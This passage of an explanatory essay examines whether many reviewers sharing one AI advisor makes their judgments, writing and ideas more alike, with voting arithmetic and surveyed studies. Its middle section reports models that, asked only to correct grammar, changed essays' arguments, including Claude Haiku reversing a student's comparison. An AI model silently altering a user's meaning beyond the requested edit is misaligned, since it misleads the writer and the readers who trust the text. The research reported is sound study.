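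The reply about the number of jobs doesn't apply to most checkers. An appeal court, for example, doesn't have to overturn a fixed number of verdicts. If the trial judge and the appeal judges consult the same advisor, a defendant whom it wrongly judges guilty could lose at every level. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing can exclude more people where places aren't limited in this way, as with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

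### Pooling what many algorithms know

Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the argument that monoculture wastes information. Several equally accurate algorithms with separate errors provide more information together than any one of them does alone. They describe a model by Peng and Garg in which each firm scores candidates with its own algorithm, and a candidate gets an offer if any score clears a common bar. As the number of firms grows, the market becomes almost certain to hire only the best candidates. A single imperfect algorithm can't achieve this, however many firms use it. The result holds only if very large scoring errors are rare. If they are common, the highest scores go to the luckiest candidates, and hiring with many algorithms becomes no better than chance.

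In practice, neither people nor algorithms err independently. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and developers train algorithms on overlapping data. When all its competitors rely on the same ranking, a firm also has a reason to look for new information, because it can hire good people the others overlook.

The most important reply here is that a single shared algorithm can be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several others, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, and gave each algorithm's estimates a typical error of 0.5. They compared three arrangements: one ordinary shared algorithm, a separate algorithm for each firm, and a shared ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates. Firms using the ensemble hired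 the best candidates, firms using separate algorithms came close behind, and firms using the ordinary shared algorithm did worst. With 25 firms, averaging reduces the typical error of an estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, and every firm can use that better estimate, whereas firms with separate algorithms each see only their own.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection is that monoculture explores too little. Suppose cities can repair old bridges by two methods, and the better method happens to fail in its first few trials. If every city consults the same record and picks the method that looks better, no city tries the truly better one again, and the record is never corrected. If the cities form several groups that keep separate records, at least one group will probably get better early results from that method. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 such choices between two options and found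 that the more separate groups there were, the less often the combined results pointed to the wrong option. They also prove that, over a long enough series of choices, one shared record is more likely to mislead than separate ones.

They soften this objection too. Google and Netflix deliberately show some uncertain results to learn about them, and a few users who ignore recommendations can generate enough information for everyone. Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. Even with that exploration, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. A shared ensemble made better hires than either, and society learned about as much about the candidates as it did with separate algorithms.

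Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such ensembles are practical. A developer building one from hiring managers' judgments would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Collecting all the data that separate firms use may also cost more than it is worth.

A panel of eleven reviewers who judge a file alone and then vote is already something like an ensemble, though, because the vote pools eleven separate judgments. The success of ensembles in these simulations therefore supports letting reviewers judge before they consult the AI advisor, unless the advisor has information that the panel as a whole lacks. A language model is trained on far more text than any panel has read, but it doesn't have the reviewers' own judgments of this bridge.

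### A better advisor for the eleven reviewers

The strongest argument for sharing may just be that the advisor is very good. In the earlier voting example, an advisor that was right 85% of the time, with a reliance rate of 0.6, reduced the majority's accuracy from 92% to 86%. Suppose the advisor is instead right 95% of the time. Each reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and the majority's becomes

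0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.058 ≈ 0.95

The panel now decides wrongly in about 5% of cases instead of 8%. When the advice is wrong, the majority is still right only 6% of the time, but the advice is now wrong a third as often.

Bigger panels have less to gain from the advisor. Without it, the majority of fifteen independent reviewers would be right 95% of the time, and the majority of seventeen would be right 96% of the time. Heavy reliance also isn't the best use of the advisor. At a reliance rate of 0.3, the majority of eleven would be right 96% of the time and would overrule bad advice 47% of the time.

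A panel whose members already make the same mistakes has less accuracy to lose by sharing an advisor. In the version of the bridge case where one file in six is misleading, the majority was right only 83% of the time. If the reviewers adopt the weaker advisor's answers at a rate of 0.6, and its errors are unrelated to whether the file is misleading, the majority's accuracy rises to 85%. The same advisor made the independent panel less accurate. At that reliance rate the panel is about as accurate as its advisor, so it benefits if the advisor is more accurate than the panel was on its own.

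### Estimates with a shared advisor

The same thing happens with estimates, where the arithmetic is easier. Suppose 25 people estimate the cost of repairing the bridge. They are right on average, and each has a typical error of 10. The advisor is also right on average and has a typical error of 5. Everyone sees its estimate and moves halfway towards it, so the group's final average is half its original average plus half the advisor's estimate. If the advisor's errors are unrelated to people's, then on average

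squared error with advice = ¼ × squared error without advice + ¼ × 5²

If people's errors are independent, the group's squared error without advice is 100/25, or 4. With advice it is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. The group's typical error therefore rises from 2.0 to 2.7, even though the advisor is twice as accurate as any individual.

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the squared error without advice is 23.2. With advice it is 5.8 + 6.25 = 12.05, so the typical error falls from 4.8 to 3.5.

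| Correlation between people's errors | Group's typical error alone | Group's typical error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.045 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

Advice makes no difference when the squared error without it is 25/3, or about 8.3, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.045. This is very low, and the correlation among people who read the same file or trained in the same profession could easily be higher.

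Each individual's typical error falls from 10 to 5.6, whatever the starting correlation between errors. The errors also become more correlated. In the group that started with a correlation of 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.36 and the effective number of judgments falls from 4.3 to 2.6, but the group is still more accurate because each judgment has a smaller error. A rise in error correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that advice has harmed a group.

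Half weight is just an example, and the best weight for the group may not be the best for its members. An individual minimizes their typical error by giving the advice 80% of the weight. If all 25 independent people do this, each has a typical error of about 4.5, but the group's typical error doubles from 2.0 without advice to 4.0. The group would do best at 14%, which would lower its error to 1.9. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the group is close to one half, and even at 80% the group does better than it would without advice.

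All of these figures assume that the advisor's errors are unrelated to people's. That assumption favors the advisor, since models learn from what people write and may share their biases. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and 0.3 with the advisor's, the group's typical error falls only from 4.8 to 4.4. The benefit disappears when the correlation with the advisor's errors reaches about 0.45, or only 0.16 in a group whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another.

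Advice can also reduce a bias that everyone shares, but not if the advisor has the same bias. If 25 people all guess 10 too low, moving halfway towards an unbiased advisor's guess cuts their bias to 5, while an advisor that also guesses 10 too low leaves it unchanged.

### How independent people were to begin with

Institutions often seek different perspectives by choosing people from different backgrounds. For numerical estimates, this seems to help less than one might expect. In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) used surveys and simulations to compare small crowds of similar people with more varied ones. They found that a socially diverse crowd does better only when people's social identity predicts their judgments, the effect is at least moderate in size, and the average estimates of the different social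 groups lie on opposite sides of the truth.

A calculation shows why the last condition matters. Suppose two social groups' average estimates differ by 4, and individuals' estimates scatter independently around their own group's average, typically by 10. If the truth lies midway between the two averages, the average of ten people's estimates is typically off by 3.7 when all ten come from one group and by 3.2 when five come from each. If the truth lies 10 above the midpoint, the figures are 10.7 and 10.5, so mixing the groups hardly helps.

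This supports the case for shared advice to some extent, because a panel that looks varied may have had little independence to lose. But the finding concerns averages of separate numerical estimates. The summary of a related project, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, notes that social diversity does help group judgment in some other contexts. *Hidden figures* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which people traded fictional assets online, responding to one another's decisions. Prices in ethnically diverse markets fitted the true values 58% better than those in homogeneous ones. Diversity also has purposes besides accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* (2018) mentions that a varied jury or board can help represent the interests of a varied population.

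Differences in thinking can still be valuable. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that crowds combining intuitive and analytical judgments did better than crowds using only one kind. The researchers compared judges' errors in two of the three experiments and found that the errors of intuitive and analytical judges were less correlated with each other than the errors of judges who thought the same way. In the third, analytical judgments were more accurate individually, but the mixed crowd still beat the purely analytical one. If an AI advisor led everyone to reason the same way, a panel could lose this benefit even if its members' backgrounds stayed just as varied.

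Ordinary crowds may be easier to beat than the jury theorem suggests. Across the 1,000 questions that Simoiu and colleagues put to people, the crowd's answer was on average more accurate than about 65% of individual answers, so roughly a third of individuals did better than the crowd on a typical question. An advisor as good as those individuals on most questions could improve on the crowd, even if consulting it made people's answers much less independent.

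### Where the two views part

Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they expect different values for its inputs. One input is the advisor's accuracy on the questions reviewers face, which may differ from its accuracy on tests. At a reliance rate of 0.6, the advisor must be right about 92% of the time to help eleven independent reviewers, but only about 83% of the time to help the eleven who sometimes receive a misleading file.

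That difference comes from how correlated people's errors already are, which someone would have to measure before people start using the advisor. It also matters how often people rely on the advice, and especially whether they rely on it less when it is wrong.

The remaining quantity is the chance that the advisor is compromised. With the 95% advisor and a reliance rate of 0.6, the panel gains about three percentage points of accuracy. That gain would disappear if someone slanted the advice towards the wrong answer in more than about 3% of cases. The tolerable share is much smaller if the slanted cases are the important ones. If a wrong decision in those cases did 100 times as much harm as in an ordinary case, slanting about one case in 3,000 would cancel the benefit.

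## Whether AI help makes people's writing and ideas more alike

Before the bridge reviewers vote, they write reports, raise objections and suggest explanations that the engineers may have missed. They can only choose among possibilities that someone has put forward. If the same AI model helps every reviewer with this work, the panel could vote without hearing an important objection that someone would otherwise have raised.

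In an earlier example, each of eleven reviewers had a 10% chance of thinking of the decisive question, so at least one of them would raise it 69% of the time. Suppose now that an AI model's list of suggested questions includes the decisive one 30% of the time. With probability 0.6, a reviewer takes all their questions from that list, and otherwise they think alone. Each reviewer's chance of raising the question more than doubles, from 10% to 22%. But when the list lacks the question, only the reviewers who think alone can supply it, and the chance that at least one of them does is 36%. The panel's chance is therefore

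0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.36 ≈ 0.55

which is lower than the 69% it had without the model. If every reviewer thought alone first and then added the model's list, the panel's chance would rise to 78%. So it matters whether AI help makes people's ideas overlap, and also whether it replaces the ideas they would have had anyway.

### How researchers measure likeness

Most studies of AI and writing compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, like the coordinates of an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can then measure a group's diversity as the average distance between its members' texts, where distance is 1 minus the similarity.

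Embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its conclusion. If one report argues that a bridge is beyond repair and another argues that it isn't, they might score as nearly identical because both could discuss the same piers, loads and costs, even though they would lead to opposite votes.

Researchers can instead sort ideas into groups that amount to the same thing and count how many are unique. The result depends on how finely they sort, and also on how many ideas they compare, because a bigger pool offers more chances of a match. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, correct for the size of the pool. Suppose that N essays each make one main argument, and that a given argument matches d of the others. In a random sample of m essays that includes it, the chance that it has no match is

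C(N − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average of this chance over all the arguments is the unique rate. In a pool of ten, an argument that matches two others would be unique in 28% of samples of five, but it would never be unique if the researchers looked at all ten.

Other studies measure only style, such as how much the complexity of the writing varies between authors. That variation can shrink even if no author changes their opinion.

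### Stories, toys and bus routes

One of the clearest experiments on this subject is still an early one, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without help, a second could ask GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most people who had the option used it. Another 600 people then read six stories each, without knowing at first which writers had been offered AI ideas.

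Readers rated the stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher than the unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable they were. Nearly all the benefit went to less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified with a test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas, these writers caught up with the most creative ones.

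But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. These increases look tiny because embedding scores fall in a narrow range. Even the unaided stories averaged 83 for similarity to AI ideas their writers had never seen. Scores within the unaided group spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were about a tenth of that range. Writers given AI ideas also seem to have anchored on them, since their stories were about 5% closer to those ideas than the unaided stories were.

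Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran six brainstorming experiments in which people thought up gifts, toys and new uses for household items. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, report that ChatGPT greatly helped individuals, raising the rated creativity of ideas by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* and found that ChatGPT had made the whole pool of ideas less diverse.

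The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that when people were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people working without AI were unique. Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Web searches don't seem to have the same effect. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches came up with the most unique concepts.

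Part of the overlap came from the users. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, notes that participants often typed similar prompts, and a model that gets the same request many times will draw its answers from the same distribution. This is a particular worry for checkers, because eleven people with the same bridge file and the same yes-or-no decision are likely to type nearly the same thing.

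de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, have since combined the results of 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working without it. A shorter version for a conference, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334, which means that AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a random unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small but statistically significant, and they found no sign that a failure to publish null results explains it.

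The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Reviewing a bridge file is much more like the transportation problem. This pattern may have a limit, though. In one of the brainstorming experiments, ChatGPT did not clearly reduce diversity, and Meincke and colleagues suspect that the task was too narrow for ideas to differ much in the first place.

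De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that published essays and artworks became slightly more alike after AI tools became common, so the effect probably also occurs outside the laboratory. In a few experiments, it persisted when people went on to new tasks without AI. If that finding is right, keeping AI out of a panel's deliberations wouldn't fully prevent the effect if members use AI at other times. But few studies tested either point, and de Rooij and Biskjaer treat both results as tentative.

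### Style and meaning

Zhivar Sourati, who argued in the paper discussed earlier that models narrow how people write and think, also led *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of writing style that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The team analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly stories posted on Reddit, local news articles and summaries of computer science papers. For each month, they measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text.

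In all three collections, that variation declined after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, relative to the earlier trend. Among the stories and the paper summaries, months with more AI-written text also tended to precede months with less variation. These patterns suggest that AI use contributed to the decline, but they don't prove it. Variation in the paper summaries was already falling before ChatGPT existed. In the news articles, AI use didn't significantly predict the decline, and much of the drop came as soon as ChatGPT was released, when few local reporters could have been using it.

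The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Sourati and colleagues had three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, polish 2,000 stories and paper summaries written before ChatGPT. Across collections and models, the variance in complexity fell by 21–50%. The typical distance between a text and the average fell by less, about 11–29%, because variance is a squared quantity. The variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve main combinations of model, instruction and type of text. It rose in one, when Llama corrected the grammar of the paper summaries.

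Polishing also hid some information about the authors. Software trained to guess an author's age, politics or personality from their writing did worse on the polished texts, though still better than chance. After polishing, it more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats. Someone reading the reports of a varied panel might therefore think that one type of person had written them all.

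According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The evidence that the meaning was preserved is that 87% of the polished texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. This shows that the models stayed on topic and kept most of the content. But this measure could easily miss a changed verdict, since the verdict in a checker's report may depend on a single "not".

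In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. They gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three newer models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly shifted the essays in the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar.

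One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model told to fix the grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but only until the country could introduce the cars efficiently. In the bridge case, an edit like this would reverse a reviewer's reasoning while making the report look tidier.

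Abdulhai and colleagues say that the edited essays came to favour self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of how many essays changed sides. The essays' writers also had no chance to reject the edits. A careful reviewer would probably notice if an edit reversed the meaning of a sentence in their own report, but might miss it after checking many reports that day.

In their other experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini as they wrote. Roughly half of those 55 had the model write much of their essay. Compared with people who had no access, these heavy users were 69% more likely to stay neutral. They also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

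However, the heavy users chose to rely on the model, and people who don't much care whether money brings happiness may be more likely both to avoid taking a side and to let a model write for them. Comparing everyone who was offered the model with everyone who wasn't would avoid this problem. People who used the model only to look things up or ask for advice wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. That fits the idea that the harm comes when AI replaces a person's own thinking, but these people also chose how to use the model.

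### Reviewers who let a model write the review

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied referees at a large machine-learning conference in 2026. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews as AI-written, although the conference forbade AI-written reviews. The team picked about 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by a model, so differences between the two kinds of review can't be explained by differences in the papers.

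The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than the AI to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI-written reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers could repeat the work.

If one referee in four uses a model, the panel might benefit, because somebody now asks about reproducibility. If all of them do, a confusing paper may get through because nobody points out the confusion. The comparison can't show which is happening, because it pairs one AI-written review with one human review and doesn't measure how closely two AI-written reviews of the same paper agree. It also doesn't show whether the AI or human scores were more accurate.

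### The reasons behind a position

Disagreement on a panel is more useful when its members have different reasons, because a weak reason is easier to spot beside a better one. Kim and colleagues studied reasons using two published series of debates. In the *New York Times* series, invited contributors wrote 1,039 short essays on 195 questions, and the *Boston Review* series had 61 forums with longer pieces. Five AI models then wrote essays on the same questions.

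In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human contributors' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping the excess. Two of the nine human writers also made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how definitions of cleanliness differ between cultures.

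Editors had presumably chosen contributors who would disagree, so the human figure is probably higher than it would be for eleven reviewers from the same profession. The models also wrote their essays alone, as they would for a person who handed over the whole job. A person who edits the draft might restore some variety. On yes-or-no questions, 63% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76% of the human essays. 9% were neutral, compared with 7% of the human ones, a much smaller difference than among the people writing about money.

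Asking the models to vary their answers helped a good deal, and between 45% and 82% of their main arguments were then unique, depending on the model. Together, the five models covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made. They were therefore most likely to miss lone objections, which are often the most valuable thing a checker can contribute.

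Kim and colleagues then compared the supporting reasons in essays that shared a main argument. In the human essays, 41% of these reasons were unique, compared with 9% in the models' essays. The team also gave the models a particular writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. Having the same model write as different people raised the share of unique reasons only to 18%.

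This resembles a natural way of using AI, in which a reviewer decides how to vote and then asks a model to write up the reasons. A panel of reviewers who did this could still disagree about the verdict but lose most of the variety in its reasoning. The human essays also tended to rely on specific cases and remedies, while the models' essays relied more on general principles. In the bridge example, the inspector had measured the wrong pier, which general principles about infrastructure would be unlikely to reveal.

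### When ideas stayed varied

Not every experiment has found that AI makes ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), more than 800 people from over 40 countries each suggested a creative use for an everyday object, such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, they saw example ideas. In some groups all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others a few or many came from ChatGPT. Their answers became examples for later participants, which made it possible to follow ideas as they spread.

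Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse and made that diversity grow faster from one participant to the next. Seeing a few had no such effect, and neither amount made individual ideas more creative. Labeling the examples as "AI" made no overall difference.

One likely reason is that the groups without AI saw other people's ideas, which can also lead people to converge, so the ideas ChatGPT was compared against were already fairly repetitive. Participants also saw AI ideas without asking for them, which avoided the similarity that can arise when many people send a model the same request. And finding uses for a shoe is the kind of open-ended task where de Rooij and Biskjaer found less convergence. These explanations are guesses, but AI suggestions might reduce diversity less on a panel that already circulates its members' drafts than on one whose members work separately.

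The result also bears on the worry that ideas will grow more and more alike as people and AI learn from each other. In this experiment, ideas passed from person to person for many rounds, and AI added variety. However, nobody retrained ChatGPT on the participants' answers, so the experiment did not test that part of the loop.

Burtch (2026) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* that many studies mistake similar wording for similar ideas, and that the two are easier to separate in computer code. He uses 61,565 programs that people submitted from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

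Many programs set a seed, a number that lets other people reproduce the program's random steps. Programmers usually don't care which number they use, and some have long chosen 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of programs with a seed that used 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026.

Burtch then compared whole programs using two measures. One counts the literal words and symbols in the code. The other is an embedding designed to capture what the code does, which he checked on sample programs that differed in method or only in names. After ChatGPT's release, contestants' code became steadily more alike in its literal text, but he found no significant convergence in approach. The convergence was strongest in things like variable names and data-loading code, and absent in the choice of machine-learning algorithm.

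People who had competed before ChatGPT also wrote more similar code afterwards, though their approaches stayed about as different as before. The new similarity in code therefore didn't come just from beginners joining the contests.

Approaches may have converged slightly. Over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the average distance between them fell by an estimated 5% relative to the earlier trend, though the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of about 16%. Contests with more AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches. But the results from Burtch's second measure of variety, which estimates how many independent directions a contest's solutions spread out in, are compatible with at most a very small decline. If approaches are converging, they are doing so much more slowly than wording.

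Burtch's explanation is that people converge on whatever they leave to the model. A contestant who asks for a particular algorithm but doesn't specify the seed will get that algorithm with the same seed as everyone else. This would also explain much of the other evidence. The toy inventors could leave the whole idea to ChatGPT, and their ideas became alike. Sourati's models received finished texts and mainly changed the style.

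Kaggle contestants have an unusually strong reason to make the important choices themselves, because a solution that matches everyone else's won't win. But panels rarely reward a member for giving a different reason from the others. A busy reviewer who asks a model "what is wrong with this file?" lets it make the most important choice, which is what to count as a problem.

### From similar text to shared mistakes

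Two hypothetical panels of eleven reviewers each report on the same bridge. On the first, everyone drafts with the same model, so the reports share a structure, a vocabulary and several whole sentences, but each reviewer went to the bridge and measured the piers. On the second, everyone writes in their own style but relies on the same wrong load figure from the engineers' file. Comparing the reports' embeddings would show the first panel as far more uniform, even though the second panel's reviewers would share an error.

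Convergence in wording has the best evidence behind it, but it is the least alarming kind for judgment. A common format might even help a panel by making reports easier to compare. The main danger is that readers lose a clue about whether reports are independent. An unusual phrase in two reports used to suggest that one author had copied the other or that both had relied on the same source. If models give everyone the same phrases, readers can no longer tell whether the phrase came from a shared source or a shared writing tool.

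Convergence in ideas matters more than convergence in writing, and it seems most likely when people face a defined problem and let a model choose the substance. Some checking works this way, but far from all of it. Even then, overlapping ideas aren't always a loss. A review panel has done its job if nine reviewers raise the same objection and that objection is right.

To measure the error correlation, researchers need questions with known answers and a record of who got which ones wrong. None of these experiments on writing and ideas has that, because there is no correct story or toy. The closest evidence is a side result in Burtch's contests. Contestants can see how well their programs do on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decides the final ranking. Programs tuned too closely to the visible part do worse on the hidden part. In contests where the submissions were more alike,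 scores dropped more from the visible part to the hidden part, as one would expect if contestants were making the same mistake. Burtch treats this only as an association. Another possible explanation is that some contests offer one tempting shortcut, which makes the programs similar and the scores drop whether or not anyone used AI.

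## Whether AI advice makes people's factual judgments more alike

In a few experiments, many people answered questions with known answers, and only some participants received AI advice. The results conflict on whether advice makes people's errors more alike.

### A hundred photographs

The founding study, *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It tested how an AI's advice affects what people know that the AI doesn't. *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, later reused the data and describes the set-up. On one day in August 2019, the original researchers recruited 458 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Everyone saw the same 100 photographs and, for each, chose among ten categories, such as "Swiss mountain dog". They had 13 example pictures per category and earned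 five cents for each correct choice.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group, of 146 people, worked alone. The second, of 160, saw the answers of an image-recognition program, which was right on 77 of the 100 photographs. The third, of 152, saw the program's answers and its level of confidence.

In an experimental study by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, people who received AI advice were more accurate individually, but their choices converged and they lost some of their unique human knowledge, meaning what people get right and the AI gets wrong. The researchers then used the data to simulate groups. They describe the advised groups as "far less effective" than groups without AI.

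*Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans* gives a sense of the size of the effect. For each crowd size from one to ten, it fits a straight line that predicts the crowd's accuracy on a photograph from the program's certainty. Averaged over all the photographs, those lines imply roughly the following:

| People in the simulated group | Working alone | With the program's answer | With its answer and its certainty |
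|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 76% | 83% | 84% |
| 5 | 82% | 83% | 86% |
| 10 | 86% | 83% | 86% |

Ten people working alone are 18 points more accurate than one person working alone, but ten people who see the program's answer are only about three points more accurate than one person who sees it. Advised groups are more accurate than unadvised ones up to about six people, and less accurate beyond that. At ten people they are only three points behind, a smaller difference than "far less effective" suggests.

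The loss is much larger on the hard photographs than on average. Where the program gave its own answer a 40% chance of being right, the lines put one person's accuracy at about 56% alone and 54% with advice. Pooling the answers of ten people raises accuracy to about 81% if they work alone, but leaves it at 53% if they are advised, because advised people get the same photographs wrong. Where the program was 95% certain, advice raises the accuracy of even a crowd of ten, from about 89% to 99%.

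Showing people how certain the program was made them follow its wrong answers less, but also its right answers slightly less. Individual accuracy barely changed, and Fügener, Walzner and Gupta concluded that the extra information brought no meaningful improvement. However, their results for crowds suggest that it can still help a group. With certainty shown, groups of ten reach about 62% accuracy on the 40% photographs, and over all the photographs they match groups of ten working without the program.

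These groups were simulated. Nobody discussed a photograph or voted on one, and the program offered a category without giving a reason, whereas a chatbot would give one. The task also suited crowds without AI advice unusually well. With ten categories, the wrong answers of people working alone can scatter over nine of them, so the right category may win with a minority of the votes. When eleven reviewers vote yes or no on a bridge, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so the right answer needs a majority. A real panel would probably have less independence to lose than the simulated crowds did, and would gain less from it.

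### Errors that became less alike

In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, by contrast, people's errors were less alike when they had an AI's help. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared people who never had this help with people who had it during training, during the task, or both. Its score for how far people in each condition shared their errors was 47 without AI, 41 with help only in training, 26 with help only during the task, and 21 with help throughout.

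People who had advice during the task therefore made errors that were less alike, the opposite of the result with the photographs. Some of this fall in similarity may only reflect that advised people made fewer errors overall. But *Tool and Trainer?* also reports that people who had help during the task gained more from pooling their diagnoses, which fewer errors alone wouldn't easily explain.

The most likely reason, though the experiment doesn't establish it, is that people's errors were already similar before they used AI. People without AI were right 68% of the time, and a majority vote raised that only to 70.5%. Three people with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached 75.6%, so the voters were already missing many of the same cases. If the AI is good at those particular cases, it removes the shared errors and leaves the individual ones, such as lapses of attention.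 In the photograph experiment, people working alone gained a great deal from pooling their answers, so their errors were more independent to begin with and the program had more room to make them alike.

AI help given only during training did not have this benefit. It raised individual accuracy slightly, to 71%, and the accuracy of three-person majority votes to 73.3%. If the three people had judged independently, their majority would have been right 79.7% of the time, so the gap between actual and independent votes widened slightly. People's judgments remained about as dependent on one another as before.

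Both experiments used programs built for one kind of image. Language models answer almost any question in fluent prose, and people may find them harder to overrule. Shaw and Nave ran experiments with ChatGPT in which they secretly varied whether its advice was right. In the experiment that Futurism's *Just Giving Up* calls the most striking, 359 people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

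A difference that small hurts a panel's accuracy. In the voting example of the bridge reviewers, heavy reliance did little harm if people adopted wrong advice half as often as right advice, but here they adopted the two almost equally often. If four people in five follow wrong advice, at most one in five is right on those questions, and a majority of eleven would be right only about 1% of the time. Some followers may already have held the same wrong belief, so the rates may overstate the effect of the advice.

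### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

If millions of people consult the same few models, any effect on the diversity of their judgments might be visible outside experiments. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for one on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and product launches. Metaculus is well suited to this because each question eventually has a definite answer and the site keeps a history of the community's combined forecast.

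Spiro first checked whether different models make the same errors. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. He included the background text but not the outcomes, and asked each model for the probability of yes. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three got right with extreme confidence. The average correlation was then 0.78.

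Much of the 0.77 correlation comes from this way of measuring errors, so it doesn't prove that the models share blind spots. When something unexpected happens, every forecaster's error shifts in the same direction. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions and independently pick random probabilities around 40%, typically 20 points away from it. If 40% of the events happen, their errors will correlate at about 0.86 because both are measured against the same outcomes.

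Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people, but a fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Whatever the cause of the correlation, it means that averaging the three models would help little. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

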